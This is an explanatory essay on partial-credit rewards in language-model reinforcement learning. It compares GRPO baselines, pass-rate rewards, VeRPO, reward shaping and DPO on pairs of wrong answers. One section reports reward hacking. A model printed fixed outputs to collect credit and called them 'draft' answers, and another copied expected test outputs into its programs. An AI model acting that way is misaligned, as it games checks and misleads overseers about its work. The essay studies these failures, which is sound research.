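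Even if the ranking is sound, training can reinforce a wrong answer because its reward is above the group's average. Garg and colleagues give an example in which a model judges another model's answers. The judge sees a question with two candidate answers, one right and one wrong, and rates each at −2, −1, 1 or 2. Its reward is 1 or 0.5, depending on the margin, if it rates the right candidate higher. The reward is −1 if it rates the two equally or the wrong one slightly higher, and −2 if it rates the wrong one much higher.

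In the example, the model rated the right candidate −1 and the wrong one 1, so its reward was −1. The group's mean was −1.125, so the response's advantage was −1 − (−1.125) = +0.125, and the update reinforced it. A group of eight would have this mean if seven responses scored −1 and one scored −2, and GRPO would then reinforce seven failures because the eighth was worse. In one batch from early in training, 18% of the responses were failures with a positive advantage.

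When training reinforces a mediocre answer, a better one may take a very long time to overtake it. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) show why in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. In the simplest case they analyze, the push that training gives an answer equals its probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward. Suppose a model says 255 mg 30% of the time, for half credit, and the correct 250 mg 1% of the time, for full credit. All other answers get no credit, so the average reward is 0.16. The push is 0.30 × (0.5 − 0.16) = 0.102 on the near-miss and 0.01 × (1 − 0.16) = 0.0084 on the correct dose, so the near-miss gets about twelve times the push even though its reward is half as large.

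Shang and colleagues prove that a mediocre answer can stall progress in this way for an arbitrarily long time. Giving it a low reward can speed up learning, even if that reward understates its quality. The proof covers a simplified model with a single question and exact averages instead of sampled groups, but they also report experiments in which rewarding partly correct outputs slowed language model training. This is a danger when the model is much more likely to produce a partly correct answer than a fully correct one, which is when developers are most tempted to give partial credit.

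### A baseline with a floor

Garg and colleagues' remedy, which they call CoRPO, changes only the baseline:

baseline = the group's mean reward or the correctness threshold, whichever is higher

The threshold is the lowest reward that counts as correct, which is 0 in the judging task. When a group's mean reward is below the threshold, a response with a reward of −1 gets an advantage of −1, and one with a reward of −2 gets −2. Training discourages both, the worse one more strongly, so it still ranks failures but never gives one a positive advantage. Once the group's mean rises above the threshold, CoRPO works exactly like GRPO and scores correct responses against each other.

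They trained separate judges on coding and on mathematics, starting from the open model Qwen3-8B, and tested each on both subjects. The table gives the percentage of test questions with at least one correct answer in sixteen attempts, and the average accuracy over all sixteen.

| Trained on | Tested on | At least one right, GRPO | At least one right, CoRPO | Average accuracy, GRPO | Average accuracy, CoRPO |
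|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Coding | 87.8 | 87.2 | 67.1 | 65.5 |
| Coding | Mathematics | 88.8 | 90.1 | 60.2 | 61.7 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 89.3 | 88.4 | 63.0 | 61.5 |
| Mathematics | Coding | 83.4 | 83.9 | 47.0 | 47.2 |

CoRPO was slightly worse in the subject used for training and slightly better in the other. Garg and colleagues conclude that it teaches reasoning that transfers between subjects, but I think the evidence is too weak to support that. The mathematics test had 157 questions and the coding test 196, so the gain from 88.8% to 90.1% amounts to two questions.

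Some differences were larger on questions of medium difficulty. On these, CoRPO lowered the average accuracy of the judge trained on coding from 93.1% to 88.8% in coding and raised it from 78.2% to 82.3% in mathematics. The judge trained on mathematics did better with CoRPO on medium questions in both subjects, but its average accuracy on hard mathematics questions fell from 41.1% to 37.8%.

The floor also slowed learning on hard questions. Halfway through training on coding, GRPO had at least one right attempt on 87.0% of the hard coding questions, compared with 75.6% for CoRPO. By the end, GRPO had fallen to 81.7% and CoRPO had risen to 80.9%. GRPO would have been the better choice for those questions if training had stopped halfway.

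The floor keeps failures from being reinforced, but in a poor group it also reduces the advantage of correct responses. If the group's mean reward is −1, a correct response with a reward of 0.5 gets an advantage of 1.5 under GRPO and 0.5 under CoRPO. Garg and colleagues count this as a benefit because it prevents large updates based on a few lucky successes. Their comparison doesn't separate the two changes, so it is hard to say how much of the effect comes from no longer reinforcing failures.

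They also tried ratings from 0 to 10. With CoRPO, average accuracy within the training subject was 56% with the four-point scale and 37% with the 0-to-10 scale, though the share of questions with at least one right attempt was slightly lower with the four-point scale (83% versus 85%). Finer distinctions between responses therefore did not help here, and apparently made the signal worse.

The judging task also unusually favors a method that works by discouraging errors, because a judge that stops preferring the wrong candidate has few options left besides the right one. On the dose question, making 255 mg and 2,500 mg less likely frees probability for 250 mg, but also for 25 mg and 250 g. CoRPO's results don't show whether the floor would help on open-ended questions like this one.

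### Questions the model never solves

Giving all wrong answers the same score is a problem on questions that the model always gets wrong, where the best failure may be the only thing worth reinforcing. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on programming puzzles in a language they had invented, so that it couldn't have seen solutions. The model solved none of the puzzles in 128 attempts each, and it learned nothing from a binary reward. They then rewarded it for the share of tests that its programs passed, before switching back to the binary reward. For about 450 more steps the model solved less than 1% of the puzzles, and then its success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

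During the warm-up, almost every program that training reinforced was wrong. A floor set at full correctness would have made all of those wrong programs less likely. Reinforcing them helped the model start learning, but when Sun and colleagues kept the graded reward throughout, progress stopped after about 100 steps, with fewer than one program in 10,000 passing every test. The model needed the stricter reward to improve further.

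Agnihotri and Kapoor found much less benefit in mathematics. They trained a model on 1,758 problems that it mostly failed, and gave wrong solutions up to half credit according to how many steps came before the first error. A judge model built by their own company located the error. Between 42% and 51% of the groups contained only wrong solutions, and these groups produced a learning signal under this reward but not under the binary one. Accuracy on a separate test was 75.7%, against 75.3% with the binary reward, a difference well within the noise. On the training problems, the binary reward did slightly better.

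Developers can also get a signal without ranking failures. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) gave a small model a puzzle in which ten paths of ten nodes lead out from a center, and the model must find the path to a given end. The model never succeeded. Two of the methods they tried score each step by whether it raises the chance of eventual success, but because no attempt succeeded, every step scored zero. When they used stronger models to estimate that chance, more than half of the steps received a nonzero score in the better case, but the model being trained often degenerated into repeating characters.

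Mixing in an equal number of easier puzzles, with five paths of five nodes, worked without any change to the binary reward. The model learned to search on the easier puzzles and eventually solved the hard ones. The choice of easier puzzles mattered because with only two paths, the model learned to check two and stop, and with paths of only two nodes, it learned to look up the answer without searching.

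## Partial credit for near-misses

Sun and colleagues used partial credit to get a model started on puzzles it had never solved, but had to remove it before the model could improve further. Most training questions are easier than those puzzles. A model usually solves some of them some of the time, so it already learns something from a binary reward, and partial credit is worth using only if it teaches the model more.

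Programming is the field where it is easiest to measure how close a wrong answer is to a right one. Developers check a program by running it on a list of inputs with known outputs, so they can count how many of these tests a failed program passed. The count requires no extra testing, but it may not measure the kind of closeness that helps a model learn.

### Rewarding the share of tests passed

The pass-rate reward is simply

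reward = tests passed ÷ number of tests

whereas a binary reward pays only for passing every test. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, compared the two with all other settings fixed. They trained three open models on 3,521 programming problems, with sixteen programs per problem, and tested them on 403 new ones. One of the models also went through training with RLOO, a relative of GRPO that compares each response with the average of the others in its group and doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

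In the table, pass@1 is the percentage of single attempts that passed every test, and pass@16 is the percentage of problems on which at least one of sixteen attempts passed them all.

| Model and algorithm | pass@1, binary | pass@1, pass-rate | pass@16, binary | pass@16, pass-rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
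| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

Partial credit barely changed pass@1 except with Qwen3-4B, where pass@1 dropped by 2.2 points. It lowered pass@16 by about two points every time. A single gap of that size is weak evidence. In the first row, the model with the binary reward solved 15 test problems that the partial-credit model didn't, and the partial-credit model solved 8 that the binary-reward model didn't. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. But pass@16 fell in all four comparisons, so a small loss is more likely than a gain.

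The pass-rate reward sped up early learning. Under GRPO it was clearly ahead at first, but the binary reward caught up. The early lead was weaker under RLOO. Li and colleagues suggest this may be because GRPO's division magnifies small differences between partly correct programs when none is fully correct. By the end of training with GRPO, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model had the same outcome under both rewards on 97% of the training problems, so partial credit hadn't helped it solve a new class of problems.

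They also tried Sun and colleagues' recipe, using pass rates as the reward for the first third of training and a binary reward after that. It scored 40.6 on pass@1 and 57.8 on pass@16, almost the same as the binary reward alone. Partial credit had little room to improve results here, unlike on Sun and colleagues' puzzles.

### Programs that score well on the wrong path

In groups with at least two different rewards, 47% of programs scored strictly between 0 and 1, and more than three-quarters of the groups contained at least three different scores. These results rule out one possible explanation, that tests pass and fail together, leaving most pass rates at 0 or 1 and the graded reward nearly binary. Because the model was getting plenty of feedback, Li and colleagues examined the direction in which that feedback changed the model.

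They took a copy of the model from early in training and 392 problems on which each of its sixteen programs failed at least one test. For each problem, they obtained a fully correct program from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, then applied one small update of the kind the pass-rate reward produces. In most cases, this barely changed the correct program's probability. When they added a rewritten copy of the correct program to the group, the update raised that probability noticeably under either reward.

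The probe can miss some progress because most programming problems have several correct solutions, and an update might bring the model closer to one that DeepSeek-R1 didn't write. The probe also covers only one step, while training took 768. Still, its result agrees with the final scores, and the updates from individual programs may explain why. Within many groups, some programs moved the model toward DeepSeek-R1's solution and others moved it away, so their effects largely canceled out.

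For example, one problem is to replace every number in a grid with the product of all the others, keeping only the remainder after division by 12,345. For a grid containing 2, 3 and 4, the answer is 12, 8 and 6. One program multiplied all the numbers together, which gives 24 here, then divided by each number in turn. This works on small grids, but on large ones the product gets so long that the program runs out of time. Taking remainders earlier would keep the product short but break the division step.

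An efficient solution avoids division. It goes through the grid once from each end, keeping running products, and then multiplies the product of the numbers before each entry by the product of the numbers after it. One program passed 84% of the tests and received a high advantage. Another program in the group was closer to the correct solution but contained a logical error. It passed fewer tests, so training made it less likely.

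A model that reliably writes the brute-force program earns 0.84 every time. If its attempts at the efficient method either pass every test or fail every test, they have to succeed more than 84% of the time to earn more on average. A model that gets the efficient method right in two attempts out of three would therefore earn more by writing a program that never solves the problem. With a binary reward, the brute-force program earns nothing, so the efficient method earns more on average even if it succeeds only once in a hundred attempts.

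To see how common such cases are, Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 compare each failed program with the correct one and label it fixable or a dead end. A small patch would repair a fixable program. Dead ends used a different basic method, relied on tricks that suited the tests, or were too slow. Of the 392 problems, 318 had both kinds of failure. In 116 of these 318 (36.5%), the best dead end passed more tests than the best fixable program. In 225 of the 392 (57.4%), at least one dead end had a positive advantage while at least one fixable program had a negative one.

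The second figure depends heavily on the judge. It fell to 41.9% when DeepSeek-R1 couldn't see each program's pass rate, and was between 21.5% and 26.6% when GPT-5.4 did the sorting. The first figure was steadier, between 28.8% and 37.4% in every variant. So in roughly two-thirds of the mixed groups, the best fixable program passed at least as many tests as the best dead end. The pass rate seems to carry some information about which failures are promising, but it is wrong often enough to waste much of the signal.

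Calling the brute-force program a "dead end" is also a judgment about learning, but a user who only has small grids would be happy with it. The 84% measures how much of the job the program already does, while a training signal needs to reflect how likely the model is to reach a complete solution from there.

### Giving rare successes more weight

In *Beyond Binary*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) blame the mix of tests. They measured how often Qwen3-8B, before any further training, passed each test in TACO, a large collection of programming problems. On 53% of the problems, more than 90% of the tests were easy, meaning that over 80% of the model's programs passed them. A program can therefore beat its group's average by passing a few more easy tests than the others, while passing a hard test that the others fail adds little to its score.

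Their method, VeRPO, recalculates the weight of every test for each group of programs:

weight of test j = exp(−2ρ_j) ÷ (N_j + δ)

N_j = Σ_k exp(−(ρ_j − ρ_k)² ÷ 2σ²)

ρ_j is the share of the group's programs that pass test j, and δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. N_j is roughly the number of tests as hard as test j. Each test k adds 1 to N_j if its pass rate is the same as test j's and almost nothing if its pass rate is very different, and σ sets how quickly the contribution falls as the pass rates diverge. The first factor gives harder tests more weight. Dividing by N_j makes similar tests share their weight, so a hundred easy tests together count no more than a single easy test.

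A program's partial reward is the sum of the weights of the tests it passes. VeRPO then adds a separate reward for complete success:

advantage = (success reward − group mean) + (partial reward − group mean)

The success reward is binary, as usual. When the model can retry after seeing the test results, each attempt it uses multiplies the success reward by 0.95. VeRPO does not divide by the standard deviation.

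An example from the paper shows why dividing by N_j matters. A problem has 100 easy tests, which 95% of programs pass, and 10 hard ones, which 20% pass.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tests passed | 90 | 50 |
| Hard tests passed | 0 | 5 |
| Pass rate | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Partial reward with difficulty weights only | 13.5 | 10.8 |
| Partial reward with VeRPO weights | 0.13 | 0.41 |

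With difficulty weights alone, a hard test counts about four and a half times as much as an easy one, but there are ten times as many easy tests, so program A still scores higher. Program B comes out ahead only after the division. It isn't clear that it should, because it fails half of the tests that nearly every other program passes. Those failures could mean that its method is good but has a bug, or that the method works only in unusual cases.

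VeRPO raised Qwen3-8B's average pass@1 across six benchmarks by 1.26 points over GRPO with a binary reward when the model had one attempt, and by 3.12 points when it had up to four. The largest gain was on Codeforces competition problems, where pass@1 rose from 31.6% to 40.4% with up to four attempts. The share of groups with no learning signal was 60 to 70% with the binary reward and less than 25% for most of training with VeRPO. The extra calculation took a tenth of a second per training step.

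Wang and colleagues also swapped in other partial rewards, with and without the separate reward for success. These are the pass@1 scores with four attempts:

| Partial reward | Codeforces, no success reward | Codeforces, with success reward | LiveCodeBench, no success reward | LiveCodeBench, with success reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 34.7 | | 30.6 |
| Plain pass rate | 29.4 | 35.8 | 29.6 | 32.0 |
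| Difficulty weights only | 35.2 | 35.1 | 30.3 | 30.6 |
| VeRPO weights | 37.6 | 40.4 | 31.1 | 33.1 |

Without a success reward, the plain pass rate did worse than GRPO with a binary reward, which scored 31.6 and 30.5. This agrees with Li and colleagues' finding. The first row shows that with no partial credit, VeRPO's remaining changes, such as the discount for extra attempts, already gained 3 points on Codeforces, so about a third of the headline gain there does not come from rewarding near-misses.

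Li and colleagues had also tried giving harder tests more weight, but saw no improvement (40.4 on pass@1 and 55.3 on pass@16). The table suggests a reason. When the success reward was present, difficulty weights alone did no better than the plain pass rate, and the improvement came from also correcting for the number of similar tests. Li and colleagues instead labeled each problem's tests easy, medium or hard by their difficulty rank within that problem. If nine tests in ten are easy, many of the tests in the "hard" third can still be easy. They also fixed the labels in advance, using the pass rates of three models, while VeRPO's weights change as the model learns.

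The two studies may also disagree less than they seem to. Li and colleagues gave their models one attempt per problem, and VeRPO's average gain with one attempt was small. The correction for similar tests is the most likely explanation for the disagreement, but it is unconfirmed because neither team ran the other's method in its own setup.

Reweighting can't change the order of two programs if one passes every test the other passes and at least one more, because any set of positive weights ranks it higher. The brute-force grid program would still rank above a fixable program that passes only some of the same small-grid tests. VeRPO can correct for the mix of tests, but it can't rank a dead-end program below another unless the other passes a test that the dead-end program fails.

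Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RefineRL*, used a simpler formula:

reward = (tests passed before the first failure ÷ number of tests)²

Squaring the fraction of tests passed reduces the reward for a half-right program more than for a nearly correct one. Suppose one program in a group of four passes every test, another passes half the tests before failing, and the other two fail at once. Without squaring, the rewards are 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, and the half-right program is 0.125 above the mean, so training reinforces it. With squaring, its reward falls to 0.25, which is 0.06 below the mean. Without the fully correct program in the group, however, the half-right one would get a positive advantage whether or not the rewards were squared.

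Fu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write programs and to repair its own earlier ones. On 175 LiveCodeBench problems, the model solved 55.2% before this training and 55.4% after training with a binary reward. With their partial-credit reward, it solved 59.9% when the reward was unsquared and 61.6% when it was squared. Even the unsquared version beat the binary reward by 4.5 points.

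The binary reward had taught this model almost nothing, which makes the case more like Sun and colleagues' puzzles, even though the result appears to contradict Li and colleagues'. In some training questions, the model had to recheck a faulty program without being told what was wrong, and Fu and colleagues note that these repairs rarely succeeded. Counting only the tests before the first failure may also have helped, but the comparison doesn't separate these causes.

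### Paying for programs that merely run

All these rewards require some correct output. In a side experiment in *Agnostics*, Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) dropped this requirement while training Qwen3-4B to program in Lua, a language that makes up about half a percent of a large public collection of code. A program that passed every test still earned 1, but one that ran without an error and printed the wrong output earned 0.2. This seems reasonable, since a program that runs is usually closer to working than one that crashes.

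The model learned to collect the 0.2 partial credit. Its reward from partial credit rose faster than its reward from full solutions, and many of its programs ignored the problem and printed a fixed text such as "0". It often described these programs as a "draft" answer, which falsely implies that it had tried to solve the problem. On 105 held-out problems, two models trained this way solved 13.3% and 15.6%, compared with 24.8% for the model trained with the binary reward. They also did worse on a LiveCodeBench test, at 18.6% and 20.2% against 23.0%, but that gap is less convincing because two other runs with a binary reward scored 19.9% and 21.6%.

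Printing a constant was a sensible response to the reward. Suppose that an honest attempt solves the problem with probability p, and that half of the failed attempts crash. The honest attempt then earns on average

p × 1 + (1 − p) × ½ × 0.2 = 0.1 + 0.9p

A program that prints "0" always gets a reward of 0.2. An honest attempt that succeeds with probability p has a higher expected reward only if 0.1 + 0.9p is more than 0.2, so p must be above 1/9, or about 11%. Before training, Qwen3-4B solved 11% of the LiveCodeBench problems in Lua, so its chances on many individual problems must have been well below that.

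For other values, let c be the partial credit and q the share of failed honest attempts that crash. The threshold is then

p > q × c ÷ (1 − (1 − q) × c)

If half of the failures crash, cutting the credit from 0.2 to 0.05 lowers the threshold from 11% to 2.6%. If no honest attempt ever crashed, the threshold would be zero, because an honest attempt would earn the same partial credit when it failed and full marks when it succeeded. The constant is therefore most likely to earn more than an honest attempt when the model is bad at the task, which is also when developers most want partial credit. In Fortran, the untrained Qwen3-4B succeeded in 0.09% of its attempts at the training problems, and a reward of this kind would have favored the constant on almost all of them.

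Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues also tried rewarding programs that passed only the public tests, which are printed in the question. The model was very likely to copy the expected outputs into its program. In the end they kept the binary reward.

*SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) gives much more partial credit. A program scores 0.2 for valid syntax, 0.4 if it also runs without an error and 0.6 if it also prints anything. The remaining 0.4 depends on passing tests. Sijwali and Saha had noticed that about a quarter of failed programs printed nothing, often because the model had written code that computed a result but didn't output it. If half of the failed honest attempts crash and the rest print a wrong answer, honest attempts outscore a program that just prints a constant only when they succeed more than a third of the time. In the pilot of twenty problems, the best model passed at least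 one test on only one problem, so the pilot can't show whether the partial credit helped.

The plain pass rate can also reward a program that doesn't solve the problem. If a problem has a yes-or-no answer and half of the tests expect "no", a program that always prints "no" scores 0.5. Fu and colleagues' rule of counting only the tests passed before the first failure removes most of this credit. When the expected answers come in random order, the same program passes one test on average before it fails, which earns very little credit when there are a hundred tests.

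### Rewards that cancel out

Reinforcement learning has a well-known theorem about when extra rewards are safe. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced several known failures to rewards for progress that a learner could exploit. For example, a reward for moving toward a goal, with no matching loss for moving away, lets a learner earn it over and over by going in circles. Their remedy was to give every state, meaning every situation the learner can be in, a number called its potential, and to reward only changes in it:

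extra reward for a step = γ × potential after the step − potential before it

The factor γ discounts later rewards and is usually 1 for language models. Adding rewards of this form, known as potential-based shaping, doesn't change which behavior is best. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also shows that any other kind of extra reward for a step, apart from rescaling, can make a worse behavior the best one unless the designer knows more about the task.

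Suppose a model works out a drug dose from a patient's weight. The potential is 0 when the model reads the question, 0.3 once it has the right weight, 0.7 once it has the right dose per kilogram, and 0 again when it submits an answer. The extra rewards are the changes in potential, +0.3, +0.4 and −0.7, which add up to zero. A model that fails at the first step gains no extra reward along the way and loses none at the end, so its total is also zero. The extra rewards therefore encourage correct steps early without changing either model's total.

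The potential must return to 0 at the end. As *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, each step removes the potential that the previous one added. No step follows the last one, so any potential left then changes the total reward and possibly the best behavior.

Partial credit for a finished answer is such a leftover, so a designer cannot rank wrong answers and also keep the guarantee. If 255 mg ends with a potential of 0.5 and 2,500 mg ends with 0, the guarantee no longer applies. If both end at 0, the guarantee applies, but the two answers get the same total. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that in tasks that reward only reaching a goal, all finite attempts that miss the goal get the same return when the final potential is zero.

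Potential-based rewards, the safe version of partial credit, would have no effect under GRPO. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that they add the same constant to the total reward from a given starting point, whatever the learner does. GRPO removes this constant when it subtracts the group's mean, so the early rewards can only help an algorithm that credits individual steps.

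Some researchers cite the theorem for language models anyway. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) adds a bonus for the quality of a model's reasoning and treats the bonus as a potential that starts at zero for the question. The shaping rewards over a whole response then add up to the bonus for the final response. The theorem doesn't show that this bonus is harmless, because the potential isn't reset to zero at the end.

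Partial credit can be harmless even when the guarantee doesn't cover it. As long as a near-miss scores lower than a correct answer, a model that can always answer correctly gets the most reward by doing so. Problems arise when the model has to choose between a safe near-miss and a risky attempt at the full solution, as with the brute-force grid program. Squaring that program's pass rate would cut its reward from 0.84 to 0.71, so the efficient method would need to succeed 71% of the time, instead of 84%, to match it. That is an improvement, but a model that succeeds with the efficient method two times out of three would still get more reward on average from the wrong program.

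### Partial credit without a test suite

In mathematics, the size of the error in a final answer is a poor measure of how close the solution was. One wrong sign in an otherwise correct derivation can turn 12 into −12, while a blind guess of 11 is off by only 1. Partial credit therefore has to be based on the steps, as in Masters's model for exams. A student who completes the early steps has shown some ability, but in training, the same marks may reward a model for doing the easy arithmetic and stopping.

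Agnihotri and Kapoor's experiment most closely parallels the programming studies, and in it, too, partial credit hardly changed accuracy. Capping partial credit at half limits the reward for a safe failure. But rewarding the steps before the first error may encourage padding, because a solution that restates the problem in ten harmless steps before going wrong can appear to get further than one that fails at a difficult second step. Fu and colleagues also tested their models on mathematics competitions, but they trained them only on programming problems, so those scores don't show how partial credit works for mathematics.

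For open-ended questions, developers can use a rubric, which is a list of requirements with points for each. The arithmetic is the same as for easy tests. A rubric for the drug question might have ten items of equal weight, with nine about things like units, timing and how to take the drug, and one about whether the dose is 250 mg. A polished answer that recommends 2,500 mg can score 0.9. The bare answer "250 mg" scores 0.2 because it meets only the requirements for dose and units.

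VeRPO's weights would correct this if most responses in the group met the nine easy items and few got the dose right. If 95% of responses met each easy item and 20% got the dose right, the answer with the overdose would score about 0.15 and the bare correct answer about 0.69. But VeRPO gives more weight to items that fewer responses meet, and in a rubric those items may be unimportant. If nearly every response gave the right dose and only a fifth mentioned how to store the tablets, the storage advice would receive most of the weight.

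A rubric needs someone to decide how much each item matters, and some rubrics also subtract points for dangerous statements. Weighting is less of a problem for program tests, because a program has to pass all of them, and a test that most programs fail is a real obstacle to a full solution.

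## Judging which of two wrong answers is better

Counting passed tests measures how close a wrong program is to correct, but most wrong answers have no such measure. If one response names the right drug at the wrong dose and another names a similar drug at a sensible dose, no formula ranks them. A person or another model can still judge which is better, and DPO can train on that judgment as a preference pair. In *Varying Shades of Wrong*, Yao, Ding and colleagues (2024) tested how well language models make such judgments and whether a model improves when it trains only on pairs in which both answers are wrong.

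### How well models rank wrong answers

To check the judges, Yao and colleagues needed to measure how close a wrong answer was to the correct one, so they chose four tasks where this was possible. The last column below shows how often GPT-4o, the best judge, agreed with the measure when ranking wrong answers from Llama3-8B, a smaller model.

| Task | Measure of closeness | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
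| Knowledge Crosswords: fill three blanks so that a set of facts holds | share of blanks filled correctly | 79.3% |
| Find the shortest path through a network | how little the path exceeds the shortest one | 65.2% |
| Write a biography of a named person | share of facts that Wikipedia passages support | 79.5% |
| COM²: multiple-choice common-sense questions | plausibility score from another model | 53.4% |

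The path measure runs from 1 for the shortest path to 0 for the longest. If the shortest path has length 5 and the longest has length 17, a path of length 8 scores 0.75 and one of length 11 scores 0.5.

Llama3-8B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o each wrote ten answers per question. Yao and colleagues threw out the correct ones and tried five ways to rank the rest:

- prefer the longer answer
- prefer the answer that came up more often
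- prefer the answer whose tokens had the higher probability
- ask a model which of two answers is better, in both orders, and drop the pair if its choice changes
- ask a model to grade each answer from 0 to 5, and compare the grades

Agreement with the measures averaged 55.3%, compared with 50% for chance. Preferring the longer answer did slightly worse than chance. GPT-4o's grades gave the best result, 70.9%, but only on the tenth of pairs with the widest gap between grades. Agreement was 64.1% on the half with the widest gaps and 39.3% on all pairs, because GPT-4o often gave both answers the same grade, which counted as an error. Direct comparison reached 62.4% after inconsistent verdicts were excluded. When the order of the answers changed, GPT-4o chose the same answer in 60% of pairs and GPT-3.5 in only 13%.

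The judges were weakest on the hardest comparisons. On the crosswords, they preferred an answer with one correct blank to an answer with none only 46.3% of the time. On chess puzzles and a harder set of network problems, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell by 23.7%. GPT-4o was also about a fifth less accurate at grading its own answers than those of the other two models. This is a problem for the most natural use of the method, in which the best available model has to judge its own wrong answers because no stronger model exists.

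### Training on wrong answers only

Yao and colleagues then trained Llama3-8B with DPO, using 4,000 pairs of wrong answers in each run. They ranked the answers in four ways: by GPT-4o's direct comparisons, by its grades on the half of pairs with the widest gaps between grades, by its grades on the tenth with the widest gaps, and by an "oracle" ranking taken from the closeness measure itself. The answers came either from Llama3-8B alone or from all three models, making eight runs per task.

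Averaged over all the runs, accuracy rose by 4.5 percentage points, although no training pair contained a correct answer. The remaining wrong answers were closer to correct by 0.074 on the 0-to-1 measures, and the calibration error fell by 0.044. Accuracy rose by 8.3 points on shortest paths, 3.2 on the crosswords, 1.4 on COM², and 5.3 on biographies, where "correct" meant that the source passages supported over 90% of the facts.

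Pairs with a right answer in them taught more. Yao and colleagues report an accuracy gain of 0.134 for right-over-wrong pairs, but that is their better setting on three tasks, while the 0.045 for wrong-only pairs averages every setting on four. Averaging every setting on the three shared tasks gives a fairer comparison:

| Training pairs | Closeness of remaining errors | Accuracy | Calibration error |
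|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong over wrong | +0.054 | +4.3 points | −0.040 |
| Half of each | +0.057 | +8.3 points | −0.081 |
| Right over wrong | +0.079 | +11.4 points | −0.047 |

The advantage of right-over-wrong pairs comes almost entirely from the crosswords, where they raised accuracy by about 24 points. On shortest paths they raised accuracy by 6.9 points, slightly less than the wrong-only pairs did.

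The mixture calibrated best. Yao and colleagues suggest that preference training usually harms calibration because it lacks wrong-over-wrong pairs, so the model never learns to tell one error from another. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) is consistent with this. In its experiments, DPO worsened the calibration of the small model Qwen3-4B, and each training pair set a correct answer against a random wrong label or an empty response. But right-over-wrong pairs also improved calibration in Yao and colleagues' runs, so the lack of wrong-over-wrong pairs can't fully explain the harm.

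They also measured confidence by the probability of the answer's tokens, and the model was extremely overconfident on shortest paths. It was right 14% of the time with a calibration error of 0.649, which implies an average confidence of nearly 80%. Training that lowered the model's confidence on every answer would reduce that error a lot without helping anyone tell its good answers from its bad ones.

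### Whether the ranking did the work

If the model improves because it learns which errors are less bad, a more accurate ranking should help it more. Yao and colleagues found that it hardly did. The correlation between a ranking's accuracy and the model's improvement was 0.26 for closeness, 0.002 for accuracy and −0.013 for calibration. The oracle ranking, which is always right by definition, produced the most accurate model in only one of eight comparisons. When Llama3-8B trained on its own wrong paths, training with the oracle ranking raised its accuracy from 14.2% to 18.2%, while training with GPT-4o's widest-gap grades raised it to 29.2%.

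One explanation favorable to the method is that GPT-4o can read the reasoning in an answer, while the path measure uses only the final path, so GPT-4o may reward a sound approach that the path measure misses. Keeping only the pairs with the widest gaps also removes pairs that barely differ. If this explanation is right, though, part of the gain comes from a stronger model's knowledge, and the gain would shrink when no stronger model is available.

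It is also possible that almost any DPO training on these pairs would have helped. Yao and colleagues list the base version of Llama3-8B, which has not been trained to follow instructions, so some of the improvement may come from the model learning to answer in the expected form. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) also shows, in a toy case, that DPO can lower the probability of both responses in a pair. Suppose a model gives the correct option of four a 40% chance and each wrong option 20%. If training halves the probability of two wrong options, and the freed probability spreads in proportion over all four, the correct option rises to 50%, whichever of the two wrong options the judge preferred.

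Yao and colleagues did not run the obvious check, which is to train on the same pairs with the order reversed or decided by a coin toss. They also used a single random seed and only about 62 test questions per task (38 for shortest paths), so the gain on COM² amounts to less than one question. Four other preference-training methods failed on shortest paths. Two often collapsed, and the other two left the model worse than before. A developer would most want a judge for tasks like the medical exam questions and college science problems, for which Yao and colleagues had no measure of closeness. Wrong-only training brought no real benefit on either, and accuracy on the medical questions went from 56.6% to between 54.8% and 56.5%.

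Reinforcement learning results can be misleading without a control. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a standard mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. One proposed reason is that the model had seen the test. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could complete 54.6% of them, while Llama3.1-8B could complete 3.8%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes much of the apparent gain to the model adapting to the prompt format, and *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) argues that random rewards can make the model's existing capabilities more usable. Llama models gained little or nothing from random rewards, which is mildly reassuring for Yao and colleagues' results, since they trained a Llama model.

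Two later studies did run versions of the control, and they disagree. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argue that a model can learn from the difference between two poor responses even if both are worse than what it already writes. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family, and its average score over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. When they reversed the order, the average fell to 63.2, so the order had a small effect.

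The effect was much larger in a toy experiment on formatting. A model that normally wrote about six bold headings per response trained on pairs that preferred three headings to two. It then wrote 81, turning nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the pairs reduced the number to about one, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it unchanged. The training taught the model a direction but no stopping point. Similarly, training on many pairs that prefer the smaller of two overdoses might teach a model to keep lowering the dose past the correct one.

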